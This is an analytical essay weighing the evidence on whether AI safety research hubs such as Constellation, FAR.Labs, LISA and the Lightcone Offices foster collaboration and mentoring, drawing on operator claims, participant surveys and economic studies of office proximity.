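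Staff work hard on these introductions. The programme manager's duties included "strategically curating useful 1:1 meetings" and building relationships with more than 100 participants and experts. In the Founders Residency, each team gets a "Residency Partner", a staff member who knows the organisation and introduces it to funders and possible employees. Constellation's sample day begins with coffee with an interpretability researcher and a meeting with a visiting researcher. At 1:30 pm the founder walks with the Residency Partner, who introduces them to a possible first engineer. The longest uninterrupted stretch of work runs from 2 pm until dinner at 6:30 pm. This schedule may suit founders, who need contacts, better than researchers who need whole days to think.

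The residency replaces a four-month incubator that accepted people who had not yet decided what to start. Founders now need a settled plan, preferably one they have tested with people who know the field. The incubator also helped people find co-founders, but Constellation expects most founders entering the residency to already have one.

Constellation also runs a weekly seminar and occasional workshops. Its *Network & Research* lists a multi-day workshop on AI policy in August 2024 and a day of technical talks for people from industry in November 2025. Constellation says it earlier hosted month-long programmes, including one in which researchers worked together to explain the internals of transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots.

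During the Generator Residency in summer 2026, Eliana Du worked as chief of staff to Nicole Ross, Constellation's interim chief executive. She recounts in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* that she wanted to work with Ross because of the advice Ross gave in a short talk to the residents. Other residents worked with an assigned adviser or for an existing organisation. Joe Hajj, for instance, interviewed more than ten managers in the field and, with an adviser's help, used what they told him to design a training course.

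### What FAR.Labs and LISA arrange

According to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, FAR AI's initial aims included collaboration between members and with outside academics and industry researchers. By December 2023 it was running lightning talks, lunchtime learning sessions, workshops, happy hours and a weekly seminar, and it has since hired a community manager. Grants pay for the programmes, workshops and visitors, so these organised activities would probably be the first to be cut if the funding ran out.

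Speakers at the seminar have included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Evan Hubinger, who spoke on models that pretend to be aligned. FAR AI lists 21 sessions in *FAR Seminar* over the 89 weeks between February 2024 and October 2025, so either the list is incomplete or the seminar met much less than weekly. Members can ask visiting speakers questions, but a speaker who leaves the same afternoon can't follow a project for months.

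FAR AI does not name any joint project that began at FAR.Labs. By December 2023 the office housed AI Impacts and MATS, which had both used the Lightcone Offices. An account of what they did at FAR.Labs would have helped show whether Lightcone's disappointing results came from the people or from how Lightcone ran its offices.

Other organisations do most of the mentoring at LISA. By early 2025 it was hosting courses such as ARENA, which teaches machine learning for safety research, and the MATS extension, a further period of research for people who have finished the main MATS programme. The programmes provide the teachers or mentors, and LISA provides a workplace shared with people already in the field. LISA says it offers the programmes lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and groups that discuss new papers. It also holds hackathons and seminars. Astra's fellows in Britain can work there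 too.

LISA's staff also decide who meets whom at some events. For a dinner with 30 fellows from two programmes in Cambridge, they asked guests about their projects and planned the seating to spark ideas. LISA's *Dine & Align* reports 61 attendees, so about half were new to the building or came from elsewhere. LISA's *How can I make AI go well?* advertised an evening for professionals considering a move into AI safety, where staff would match people for rounds of short conversations. These events bring in outsiders more than they help existing members work together.

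LISA came closest to supervising researchers itself with the fellowship that Fox and colleagues planned, which included a meeting with the research director every two weeks. These meetings probably never began, at least as planned. The fellowships were part of LISA's most expensive budget, and neither of the general grants that Open Philanthropy made in July 2024 and March 2025 would have covered even the middle budget for a year. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it called the coworking space its primary project and mentioned neither fellows nor a research director. Another donor could have paid for a few fellows, and the director may have advised residents informally, but LISA does not seem to have reported either.

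### Results the operators claim

A claim about mentoring or collaboration at a hub is strong when someone who was there names the result and explains how the hub led to it. It also matters whether the hub contributed something beyond the training programme that brought the person in.

| Result | Who reports it | Link to the hub | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project | Two of the people involved | They began working with a third through Astra | Strong |
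| Jobs at METR and Redwood | The people hired | They worked with the employer during Astra | Strong, for the programme |
| Leap Labs' first full-time research hire | Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs | She met the person in the office | Fairly strong |
| Extra teachers for BlueDot Impact's workshops | Will Saunter of BlueDot | Contacts in the office | Fairly strong, but a small result |
| New projects by MATS participants | Henry Sleight of MATS | Found collaborators among LISA's members | Moderate: second-hand, no names |
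| "Multiple research collaborations" at Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo | Talented people in the building | Weak: none named |
| Four papers that Constellation features | Constellation | Authors of "some papers" met there | Weak: it doesn't say which papers |
| Five papers that LISA lists | LISA | Some authors worked mainly from the office | Very weak |
| Hires by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute | LISA | The people hired had been residents | Very weak: no names or numbers |

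Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean give the most specific account of joint work. They first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, where they began the scenario that became *AI 2027*. The three then founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland and Dean don't discuss whether they would have found Kokotajlo without Astra, but they are well placed to know where the work began. The project is still connected to Constellation. Four of its people are now Astra mentors, and two Generator residents helped it launch its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. These ties make further collaboration easier, but they also give the people involved a reason to speak well of Astra.

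Michael Chen worked with METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, during his fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood mentored Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team there. For both fellows, the fellowship was effectively a long job trial, and Constellation expects many others to join organisations that take part in Astra. These hires are good evidence that assigning newcomers to possible employers works, but neither account depends on a chance meeting. Five of the 11 mentors in the technical stream work at Redwood, so the group that started Constellation still gets to know many of its newcomers early.

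Constellation also reports that more than 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, which is about 25 people if the cohort had a little over 30, as the advertisement for a programme manager suggests. Constellation's figure for the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, an earlier month-long course with 75 participants, is over 20 per cent, or at least 15 people. Astra's mentors may not explain the difference, because Astra was longer, its applicants may already have been closer to a career in the field, and the bootcamp figure may count only people who took jobs at certain organisations.

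Constellation makes the boldest claim of any operator about papers, saying that some "only exist because their authors met at Constellation" and that others got better because people working on related problems helped one another. Beneath this claim it features four papers, including *Subliminal Learning*, on how language models pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data, and *Persona Vectors*, on monitoring and controlling a model's character traits. It doesn't connect either statement to a particular paper, so a reader can't tell whether any of the four would exist without Constellation, though a sentence from each research team would settle it.

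In *Constellation Institute, Inc*, a donation page, Constellation reports that many researchers credit collaboration there with improving their research or changing its direction. Daily conversation could plausibly have this effect, which a list of joint papers would miss. Sam Marks of Anthropic, for example, credits conversations at Constellation with shaping his views on which safety research to prioritise. But a change of direction is only a gain if the new direction is better, and in a building where many people share the same views, it may just bring a researcher's work closer to what others there already think.

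LISA's papers are weaker evidence than Constellation's, since LISA claims only that some authors worked mainly from its offices. LISA also lists research agendas that residents helped develop, such as using sparse autoencoders to find readable features inside a model. They did that work in the MATS extension, so MATS probably deserves at least as much credit.

The small results in LISA's collection of testimonials are more convincing. Rumbelow first met her first full-time research hire, who had taken the ARENA course, in the office. Hub operators hope for chance meetings like this, although Leap Labs might have found an ARENA graduate anyway by asking the organisers. BlueDot needed more people at short notice to lead discussions at workshops for the UK government, and found them through the office. Favours like this are probably much more common than joint papers, and reports of them are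 easier to believe, because people who see each other every day can easily ask for help.

One testimonial has little to do with LISA. Callum McDougall, who runs ARENA, reports that participants in its second course benefited from sharing offices with MATS participants and other safety groups, and that several later joined organisations such as Apollo. He mentions LISA's offices only as a place where he expects future participants to benefit. Still, his account supports holding courses in offices where researchers work, as LISA later did.

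### Pace's contrary report

In messages that Lightcone published, Ben Pace said he had been disappointed by how few joint projects members started at the Lightcone Offices, except among people who already had a long history together. He presented this as his impression and gave no count.

When he complained that people did little to invest in each other, he was holding them to a much higher standard than having useful chats over lunch. He had hoped members would believe that their colleagues could become "world-class people who changed the course of history", and would help them get there. One sign he looked for was whether people made songs, in-jokes and stories about the place. Soon after the opening he felt that nobody would commit themselves to it so fully. Most good workplaces would not meet this standard, and people could give each other plenty of useful advice without meeting it.

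Pace named some exceptions. Alex Mennen gave or organised talks on mathematics. John Wentworth ran "Framing Practica", exercises in applying a concept to new situations. People in the teams studying shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values, worked together hoping to do something remarkable. In each case, members organised something for others or already belonged to a team with a shared aim. So the exceptions are also evidence that contact needs an organiser, who can be a member as easily as an employee of the hub.

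The invented odds from earlier help interpret the word "few". If one lunch in a hundred had led to a joint project, 100 members coming in three days a week would have started well over 100 projects in eighteen months, and Pace clearly saw nothing like that. At a tenth of that rate, they would have started a dozen or two, which Pace might still have called few and LISA might have called many.

### Why the accounts differ

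Arranged programmes probably explain part of the difference. Constellation's best examples came from pairing people deliberately, and a fellow with a weekly meeting doesn't have to rely on meeting the right person by chance. But the Lightcone Offices also housed MATS participants, so hosting a training programme was not enough. LISA hosted the MATS extension, whose participants had already spent months on research and may have been readier to work with strangers than people who had just arrived. Pace may also have left out projects that began within MATS because the programme's organisers and mentors would have deserved the credit.

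Differences in who got in are a less convincing explanation, because Lightcone, Constellation and LISA all drew on much the same circle. A deadline might matter more. Most people now come to Constellation for a fixed term, and someone with three months in Berkeley has a reason to look for collaborators at once, while a Lightcone member with an open-ended keycard could put it off. When Constellation first invited visiting researchers, for about eight weeks in early 2024, it listed finding collaborators among the purposes of the visit.

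The motives of the people giving these accounts probably matter most. Pace was explaining why he wanted to stop running an office, so he had reason to dwell on what had disappointed him. LISA collected its tenants' testimonials while it was asking for money, and Constellation publishes accounts from former fellows while it recruits new ones. The sources are also few and closely connected. Sleight, for instance, was on LISA's advisory board, was an Astra fellow, and now works for Constellation.

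Operators' impressions can understate or overstate how much members benefit. Pace discovered some of the offices' good effects only by asking members, so an operator who doesn't ask will miss some of them. An operator who asks only satisfied members will hear almost entirely about benefits.

Hubs could easily keep better records by asking everyone who starts a joint project where they met and whether they had worked together before. FAR AI's job listing, *Co-working Space Manager*, lists tracking members' satisfaction and use of the space among the duties, but not counting collaborations. LISA promised regular reviews of its residents' impact and wanted its new chief executive to produce impact analyses, so it may already have some of this information.

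## What residents say they gained and lost

The most detailed survey of people working in a hub comes from ARENA, which ran its seventh course at LISA from 5 January to 6 February 2026. ARENA surveyed all 29 participants before the course and again on its last day. They rated the value of being at LISA 9.9 out of 10 on average, with 26 giving it 10 and three giving it 9. The average rating was 8.9 for the teaching and 8.7 for the exercises.

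The 9.9 rating is less informative than it looks. ARENA gives two wordings of the question, one about how valuable it was to work from LISA and the other about how much being there in person added to the experience. A participant who would have hated taking the course by video could answer 10 to either, even if they thought LISA was no better than a rented classroom. And since almost everyone gave the highest possible mark, the score can't show whether LISA is better than another hub they would also have liked.

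Ratings like these also change for reasons unrelated to the office. Average overall enjoyment was 9.1 among the 33 people on ARENA 4.0 and 9.3 among the 28 on ARENA 5.0. It fell to 8.9 among the 27 on ARENA 6.0 (ARENA's later report gives 8.7), then rose to 9.7 on the seventh course. The last two courses both took place at LISA with almost the same timetable. One of the few changes was that ARENA housed everyone in one apartment block near the office instead of in scattered Airbnbs. ARENA also thought the seventh group of participants was unusually strong.

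Participants' answers to an open question give a better idea of how much the office mattered. ARENA asked for the most valuable thing each person had gained, and many named more than one. Fourteen of the 29 mentioned machine learning skills, 12 mentioned personal connections in the field, and 12 mentioned the confidence to take on technical safety work. Six mentioned better career prospects and two their final project. ARENA reports these as shares of the 46 answers, which puts connections at 26 per cent, but 41 per cent of participants mentioned them. Some of those connections were presumably with classmates, whom participants would have met wherever the course was held.

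Participants also estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.4 weeks, compared with four on the course. They thought they would have needed about three weeks each for interpretability and reinforcement learning, but only 1.6 weeks each for the basics of neural networks and for evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do. The course spent one week on each subject, with the same desks and lunches throughout. If the office saved the same amount of time on each subject, it saved at most about 0.6 of a week per subject, and the teaching must account for the rest.

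MATS, which exists to pair people with mentors, had 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24 and used the whole Lighthaven campus. According to a summary of the MATS retrospective, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 on average, and the mentorship at 8.1. Mentorship was the most valuable element for 38 per cent. The other 62 per cent put something else first, which could be the company of other researchers, the stipend or the research managers.

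### Kinds of gain

ARENA published 22 comments from participants about LISA, the teachers and each other. They are grouped below by the kind of gain they describe. Some comments count twice, and four were too general to count.

| Gain | Comments | In a participant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to working researchers | 7 | "random conversations with people who are doing real-world AI safety work" |
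| Motivation and routine | 5 | "I definitely worked harder at exercises as a result" |
| Quick technical help | 4 | "David helped me understand super complicated stuff quickly" |
| Introductions and career advice | 3 | "I wouldn't have connected with a lot of people if not in person" |
| A sense of belonging | 3 | "just really enjoy being a part of this community" |
| Feedback on one's own ideas | 0 | |

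ARENA's staff chose the comments, and all 22 are favourable. The counts show what participants who were pleased talk about, but they don't show how many of the 29 would agree.

Talking with working researchers comes up most often, and a visitor to Constellation valued it too. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (December 2025) describes the visitor's two weeks with ARC, a theoretical research group headquartered inside Constellation. The visitor, who has a background in statistical physics, learned on the first tour that the building held fifteen to twenty safety organisations, and had not realised there were that many in the world. The visitor praised the "wonderful openness" of the conversations, which were mostly about people's work but sometimes strayed to consciousness or the differences between Mandarin and Cantonese. Meeting people took some effort, and the visitor sat at different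 tables to meet as many as possible.

The visitor got technical help from ARC's researchers, who supplied small problems that suited a physicist. Daily work there consisted of arguing about such problems at a whiteboard. The comments from ARENA participants are similar. In three of the four about quick help, the writers praise the course's teachers or easy access to mentors. In the other, the writer credits fellow participants for what they taught over meals and during pair programming, a benefit the writer "hadn't anticipated". An independent researcher with a desk but no host organisation would have to rely on this kind of help from peers. Joseph Miller of FAR AI got some as a visitor to LISA.

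When participants commented on motivation, they mostly mentioned having other people around and not having to organise anything. One liked not worrying about food or logistics and doubted they would have succeeded remotely. But participants also had a timetable, exercises and a programming partner, whom ARENA chose using an algorithm based on their daily feedback. A hub member working on their own project gets the meals but not the timetable, and probably gains less motivation.

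None of the 22 comments describes someone finding a flaw in the writer's idea, though LISA's founders promised this as one of the benefits. This is probably because participants spend the first four weeks of the course on set exercises and only the fifth on projects. One participant did get "a few new research directions" from talking to people in the building. Sam Marks's account of how Constellation shaped his priorities is better evidence on this point.

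Jobs are the easiest gain to check and the least often reported. When the seventh ARENA course ended, four of the 29 participants were in a hiring process for a technical safety role, and one of them said this had come directly from doing ARENA at LISA. The hub probably also helped less directly. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, one of LISA's tenants, gave a guest lecture and a careers talk.

Some participants told ARENA that LISA was the first place where they had not felt alone in their interest in AI safety. For someone who has been working from a bedroom, this may matter more than any technical advice. It could also partly explain why participants' confidence that the field was right for them rose slightly, from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, although five weeks of successful exercises would also raise confidence.

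The strongest individual claim comes from a comment on Lightcone's announcement that it was closing the Lightcone Offices. Someone who had worked there for a summer as a MATS participant estimated that talking to other alignment researchers had made them learn more than three times as fast. They were comparing the office with an earlier period among people who did not work on alignment, and they were on a training programme while at the office. ARENA's participants estimated their own gain at about 2.4 times, and residents of CEEALAR reported doing 2.2 times as much work. The three figures are similar but measure different things, and all of them rest on people's guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

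### Ben Pace's interviews

Ben Pace interviewed only 16 people, about a sixth of those with near-permanent access to the Lightcone Offices, but in more depth. The interviews took about 12 hours in total and took place before the offices closed. He asked how the closure would affect them, how Lightcone could make it easier, and how they felt the wider movement was doing. The interviewees also suggested other things Lightcone could work on.

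Pace became more hopeful about building something similar in future after learning of the office's good effects, but the messages Lightcone published don't list them. They would be among the most credible benefits anyone has reported, because Pace had already agreed to close the office and had little reason to exaggerate what it had done. However, the people he spoke to were about to lose free desks and had some reason to dwell on what they would miss.

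Members may not have thought to mention these effects until he asked, because people usually thank a colleague for useful advice, not the organization that runs the office.

Pace reported one answer, a complaint that curious newcomers are hard to tell from careerists. Experienced researchers who suspect careerism will give shorter answers, including to newcomers who are simply curious, and both lose out. Only one of the 16 is on record as saying this, though Pace shared the worry.

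### Losses

The most serious complaint, which Oliver Habryka reported in 2022, is that many alignment researchers felt they thought better away from Berkeley. He added that a lot of people he had considered promising a few years earlier now felt "a pretty active urge to stay away".

Habryka gave no names or numbers. People also tend to leave a place when things are going badly, and many would have recovered even if they had stayed. Those who left and then missed their colleagues may have been less likely to mention it to someone who shared their doubts. His report still deserves attention because he ran one of the offices and had nothing to gain by repeating it. His complaint is about Berkeley's social scene as a whole, so it applies to a hub only to the extent that the hub makes the scene harder to escape, as an office where people work, eat dinner and meet their funders probably does.

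One possible cause is pressure to conform, which one reader of the closure announcement and several Constellation members described. The visitor to ARC noticed only openness, but was there for two weeks and had a career in physics to go back to. A member whose next grant depends on people in the building has more to lose by disagreeing with them.

*The Seeker's Game*, a collection of anonymised interviews from the Berkeley scene, includes a young safety researcher who goes by Hamlet. He carefully avoids asking stupid questions because he sees the community as elitist. The interview isn't about a particular office, and Hamlet now endorses what he said less strongly. But a beginner with this habit would miss much of what a hub offers, since getting quick help depends on being willing to look ignorant. Operators would also find the problem hard to spot, because a newcomer who asks nothing may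 just seem busy.

Another loss is distraction. A member who had worked in the Lightcone Offices since shortly after they opened said that conversations there "defaulted to meta-stuff far too much", meaning strategy, forecasting and building up the field rather than research itself. The member thought that accessible subjects take over a room more easily than technical ones. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that one member in five can follow a particular technical problem and four in five can follow a discussion of strategy. At a table of four, the chance that the other three can all join in is under 1 per cent for the technical problem and about 50 per cent for strategy. People who want to include everyone will therefore talk about strategy, even if each of them would rather discuss research.

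The member proposed admitting very few people who mainly do strategy or field-building, and making sure that at least 60 to 70 per cent of members wanted to understand agents (systems that pursue goals). One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that this would lock in one approach to safety. Another didn't mind a single office specialising but didn't think Lightcone had hosted too much strategy work, because technical researchers who never discuss strategy may spend years on something useless. Both replies have a point. A hub probably can't have both deep technical conversation at every lunch table and a wide range of research agendas.

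The same member blamed free desks for some of the unpleasantness over status. When an office costs nothing, more people want to come than it can hold, so staff turn many away, and members and guests learn how they rank. The member suggested charging for space, or at least for guests beyond some minimum allowance, so that staff would refuse fewer people.

Habryka worried about being left out of an inner circle, which suggests that this sorting affected people who had already got in. Members further from the centre may have felt this more strongly, or may have known too little about the inner circles to mind.

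### Who answers, and who is missing

People who answer surveys are often those with good news. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46 per cent, replied. If 80 per cent of those who replied had reported a particular benefit, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37 per cent, if none of the others had benefited, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. ARENA avoided this problem by getting answers from everyone, but it surveyed them on the last day of the course, when friendships were new and nobody yet knew whether the contacts would lead to anything.

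Gratitude also affects the answers. ARENA's participants had eaten LISA's food for weeks, and ARENA, which wrote up the results, thanked LISA and hoped to keep holding courses there. The visitor to ARC was an invited guest who ate three free meals a day at Constellation and ended the account by telling readers that ARC was hiring. This doesn't make the praise insincere, but Habryka says free desks similarly affected how people dealt with Lightcone. Complaints about hubs tend to come from people who are anonymous or leaving, or from the operators themselves.

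Most of these accounts also lack a comparison group. ARENA could create a small one from its own records. It offered places on its seventh course to 34 of about 370 applicants, and nine of the 34 couldn't come for personal reasons. Those nine had passed the same coding test and interview as the people who came. If ARENA asked both groups a year later what they were working on and with whom, the answers would be better evidence of what the course and LISA added than ratings out of ten. Nine people are enough to detect only a large difference, though the group would grow with each course. The comparison still wouldn't separate the effects of the course from those of the building.

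The other 336 or so applicants are harder to learn from, because ARENA judged them less suitable. Hubs turn people away too, and those people probably have the least favourable view of hubs. All 16 people Pace interviewed worked in the Lightcone Offices. Someone who had been refused a desk could have told him what it was like to work on alignment in Berkeley without one.

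## What studies of other workplaces show about sitting near colleagues

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of an AI safety hub that compares the work of researchers who got desks with that of similar researchers who did not. Economists and management scholars have come closer with studies of university laboratories, medical researchers, start-ups and software engineers, in cases where something other than people's own wishes decided who would be near whom.

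### Why it matters who chose the seats

Suppose the members of a hub publish twice as many papers as safety researchers who work at home. The hub may have caused the difference, or it may have admitted people who would have published twice as much anywhere. Most hubs ask for a track record or a referee, and people who like working with others are more likely to apply. The two groups therefore differ before one joins the hub, which statisticians call selection bias. Comparing only people who had equal publication records before the members joined would remove part of the bias, but there is no record of who was more ambitious or already had a friend in the building.

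A lottery removes the problem. If a hub drew lots to give 50 desks to 100 suitable applicants, the winners and losers would differ only by chance, and any later gap too large to be chance would be the effect of the desk. Employers rarely assign offices by lottery, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a building repair changes where people sit. These are slightly weaker than lotteries because influential people may sway the process in their favour. To guard against this, researchers usually compare how much each group changed, not how the groups differ at a single point. If two groups followed the same trend before the event and diverge after it, the event is the likely cause. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

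The best-known finding about office distance is observational. Thomas Allen reported in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977) that engineers communicate much less the farther apart they sit, and that the drop is steep even over short distances. Hopes for chance meetings rest largely on observations like this. But organisations tend to seat people together because their work is connected, so some of the engineers who sat close together would probably have talked a lot anyway.

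### Laboratories that had to move

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studies whether being in the same building leads laboratories to work together. It draws on laboratory moves at the Jussieu university campus in Paris, which was full of asbestos when the French government banned it from public buildings in 1996. From 1997 a separate public body moved the laboratories in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for where the scientists wanted to go, so many ended up with neighbours they had not chosen. Catalini matched 39,527 publications to locations on the campus and followed 383 pairs of laboratories that became neighbours and 248 pairs that the moves separated.

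Simple comparisons can be unreliable. Before the moves Catalini studied, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to publish together as laboratories in different ones. During the moves, when the asbestos schedule determined which laboratories were neighbours, the difference shrank to 14 per cent, which could easily be chance. Catalini therefore compared each pair of laboratories before and after they became neighbours, allowing for trends across the campus. The average pair had a 0.4 per cent chance of publishing together in any given year. Becoming neighbours added about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as an increase of 3.5 times. Collaboration had not been rising before the moves, so the laboratories do not seem to have arranged to sit beside partners they already had in mind.

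The effect didn't appear until at least two years after a move. When moves separated neighbours, their collaboration didn't clearly fall, though the estimate is noisy. Catalini infers that a shared building mainly helps people discover each other, and that they can then keep working together at a distance.

If he is right, proximity should help most when two laboratories would otherwise not know about each other's work. He tested this by splitting the pairs according to how similar their keywords were before the moves. Pairs with little in common gained about 1.8 percentage points, and pairs with a lot in common gained about 0.6. The difference is in the direction he expected, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be due to chance.

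Other results are less favourable to shared buildings. Laboratories wrote more papers with their new neighbours, but they cut their work with other laboratories on the campus by more, so collaboration between laboratories made up a smaller share of their output during the moves. After two years or more, neighbours also cited increasingly similar literature, even excluding the papers they wrote together, while separated laboratories' citations became less similar. Neighbours' joint papers were 1.36 times as likely to reach the most-cited quarter, but there were also signs of more weak papers, perhaps because joint work had become easy enough that marginal ideas seemed worth trying.

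### Ninety minutes in the same room

A study of medical researchers at Harvard came much closer to true random assignment. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, added an experiment to a competition for $50,000 grants to improve medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where for 90 minutes they took turns standing by posters of their ideas and reading other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the main difference between people who had shared a room and those who hadn't was the chance to talk.

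Among pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms, 0.16 per cent later applied for a grant together. Among pairs who spent the hour and a half in the same room, it was 0.28 per cent, an increase of about 75 per cent. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, about eight more than Boudreau and colleagues would have expected without any effect. Because the result depends on so few pairs, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 112 per cent.

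Nearly all the gain came from people in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent. This seems to contradict Catalini's finding that new neighbours gained most when their work had little in common. The time available may explain the difference, since the Harvard researchers had a single evening and then about a month before the deadline, while the Paris laboratories had years. People who already shared a vocabulary could probably turn a short conversation into a proposal more quickly.

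Reviewers gave applications similar scores whether or not the applicants had shared a room. Boudreau and colleagues did not follow the projects to publication, and they note that such events take up attendees' time, so they can't tell whether the events benefited science overall.

### Start-ups in a coworking hub

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied the setting most like a safety hub, one of the largest technology coworking spaces in the United States, where 251 start-ups rented offices between August 2014 and January 2017. Managers gave each vacant office to a start-up from a waiting list, with priority for technology firms and local ones. The assignment wasn't strictly random, but neighbours were no more alike than start-ups further apart, which suggests that founders weren't choosing whom to sit beside.

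Roche and colleagues measured influence only by whether a start-up adopted a web technology, such as an error-tracking tool, that another on the same floor already used. A start-up within 20 metres of another was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to do this. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor generally influenced each other no more than those on different floors. However, according to *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the research, start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart also influenced each other, by over 4 percentage points, if they had access to a kitchen or other common area.

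Sitting close raised the chance of adoption by 3.7 points among pairs of start-ups in different markets, but by only about 1.4 points among pairs in the same market. Roche and colleagues think social contact explains much of this. The hub held a Friday lunch for about 250 people and recorded who came in and in what order. Neighbours attended more lunches together, and adoption was most likely between start-ups that sat close together, differed from each other and were sociable. But similar start-ups were more likely to attend the same lunches, so people left to themselves didn't seek out the neighbours they could learn most from.

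Sociable start-ups whose neighbours were neither very alike nor very different were also the most likely to raise money. This finding is weaker because, although managers assigned the offices, founders chose whether to go to the lunches. Those who had lunch with strangers every Friday may also have been better at winning over investors.

### Software engineers and their seniors

The best evidence on mentoring comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a study of software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together, some were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, and some had members in other cities or at home. Office closures in 2020 put everyone at the same distance from their team, and later orders to return brought back only the teams that shared a building. Emanuel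 and colleagues could therefore see what changed when the difference in proximity between teams disappeared and when it returned.

Engineers at this firm can't add code to the live system until colleagues have reviewed it and written comments. Before the closures, engineers on teams that sat together received about 24 per cent more comments than those on teams split between the two buildings. That gap mostly disappeared once everyone worked from home, and Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates raises feedback by 18.3 per cent. Many of the lost comments gave reasons and advice the code's author could act on. New and younger engineers lost the most feedback. Women lost more than men, partly because they asked fewer people for comments when they couldn't ask in person.

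Better feedback seems to have led to better code. After the firm ordered staff in for three days a week, engineers whose teams shared a building became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams, even though they came in only 1.9 days a week on average. Across the firm, about 3.5 per cent of code changes had a serious bug. Engineers with more experience on teams that sat together also kept writing better code after everyone had gone remote, so at least some of what they had learned lasted.

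Senior engineers, however, wrote less code when they sat near their teams than those on scattered teams did. The gap closed when the offices shut and widened again when they reopened, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) found a similar trade-off in pay. People who sat near their colleagues got smaller rises at first and larger ones later.

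### What carries over to a hub

Members of safety hubs differ from all these groups because they have usually applied to be there and already belong to the same community. They read the same forums, attend the same conferences and often share mentors or funders. Catalini's argument implies that they should gain less from a shared building, since they can already find each other. A researcher who knows nobody in the field should gain more, though this rests on a comparison whose result could be due to chance. Hub operators who prefer well-connected applicants may therefore be giving desks to the people who will meet the fewest new colleagues there.

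The rate of new collaboration in Paris gives a rough idea of what a successful hub might produce. The fifteen to twenty safety organisations at Constellation make 105 to 190 possible pairs. If each pair's yearly chance of publishing together rose by about 1.5 percentage points, as it did for the laboratories at Jussieu, two or three more pairs would publish together each year. The estimate could be well off, because organisations differ from laboratories and machine learning papers usually come out faster than papers in most sciences. Still, it suggests that a handful of joint papers a year would be a good result.

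The delay matters more for judging the hubs' record. The Lightcone Offices were open for nineteen or twenty months, less time than any of the new neighbours in Paris took to start publishing together, so Ben Pace's report of few new collaborations there is compatible with the offices working about as well as Jussieu. Fixed terms look worse by the same reasoning, since a fellow who stays three to six months leaves before the effect would normally appear, unless staff speed it up with introductions.

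The Harvard experiment gives some reason to think introductions can do this, and that they work better between people who share a specialism. AI safety researchers with related agendas are probably more like two neurologists than like a neurologist and a transplant surgeon. But the competition offered money with a deadline a few weeks away, and its rules required every application to name at least two people. Someone who meets a possible partner over lunch at LISA has no such rule pushing them to follow up. A hub could create the same push by offering small grants that only pairs of members could apply for.

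Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, argues that being close matters a lot for starting and consolidating relationships and much less for keeping them up. That would favour workshops and short visits over year-round desks for researchers who already know one another. Feedback seems to depend more on staying close, though, since the software engineers received fewer comments from teammates they already knew after the offices closed. An independent researcher may therefore need only a few weeks in Berkeley to find a co-author, but may need to stay there to get regular criticism.

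The findings on mentoring are the strongest, but they transfer least directly to hubs. The retailer required colleagues to review its engineers' code, whereas a hub member can ignore a neighbour's draft without consequences. Emanuel and colleagues also compared engineers whose own teams sat nearby with those whose teams sat farther away, so their estimate does not measure what people gain from sitting near other teams, which make up most of a hub. Remote workers at LISA are still far from their own teams. Organisations that seat their whole staff at FAR.Labs should benefit, but they could get the same benefit in any office they rented for themselves.

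Independent researchers have no team to sit near, so they depend on whether strangers will do some of what teammates would. The training programmes that hubs host come closest to the retailer's arrangement, because mentors and research managers have a duty to read fellows' work. Emanuel and colleagues also found that being a ten-minute walk apart cut feedback as much as being several states apart. If that holds for researchers, then for getting regular comments, working across town from Constellation is not much better than working from another city.

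Senior members of hubs probably also lose output by advising others, which affects the argument about selection. In the invented comparison of a well-connected researcher with a lone one, a desk for the first added 4 units of work and a desk for the second added 3. If advising people cut the well-connected researcher's own output by a unit instead of raising it by one, her desk would add only 2 units and the lone researcher should get it. Hubs rarely mention this loss, perhaps because experienced members who lose too much work to interruptions can stay at home. Hubs do have an advantage over the retailer, which lost some of the engineers it had trained to better jobs elsewhere. A charity that runs a hub loses little if a member it helped moves to another safety group.

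The coworking study is the most useful one for deciding how to lay out a building. Kitchens extended the distance over which start-ups influenced each other, so the money hubs spend on shared meals may help researchers influence each other, as well as being convenient for them. Adopting a neighbour's error-tracking tool is quite similar to the everyday help that LISA's founders promised, such as help installing a software package. But Roche and colleagues left out the ground floor, where individuals used hot desks, so their results don't cover the people most like independent researchers. Proximity helped dissimilar start-ups most, so a hub that admits only people with similar views would lose some of the benefit.

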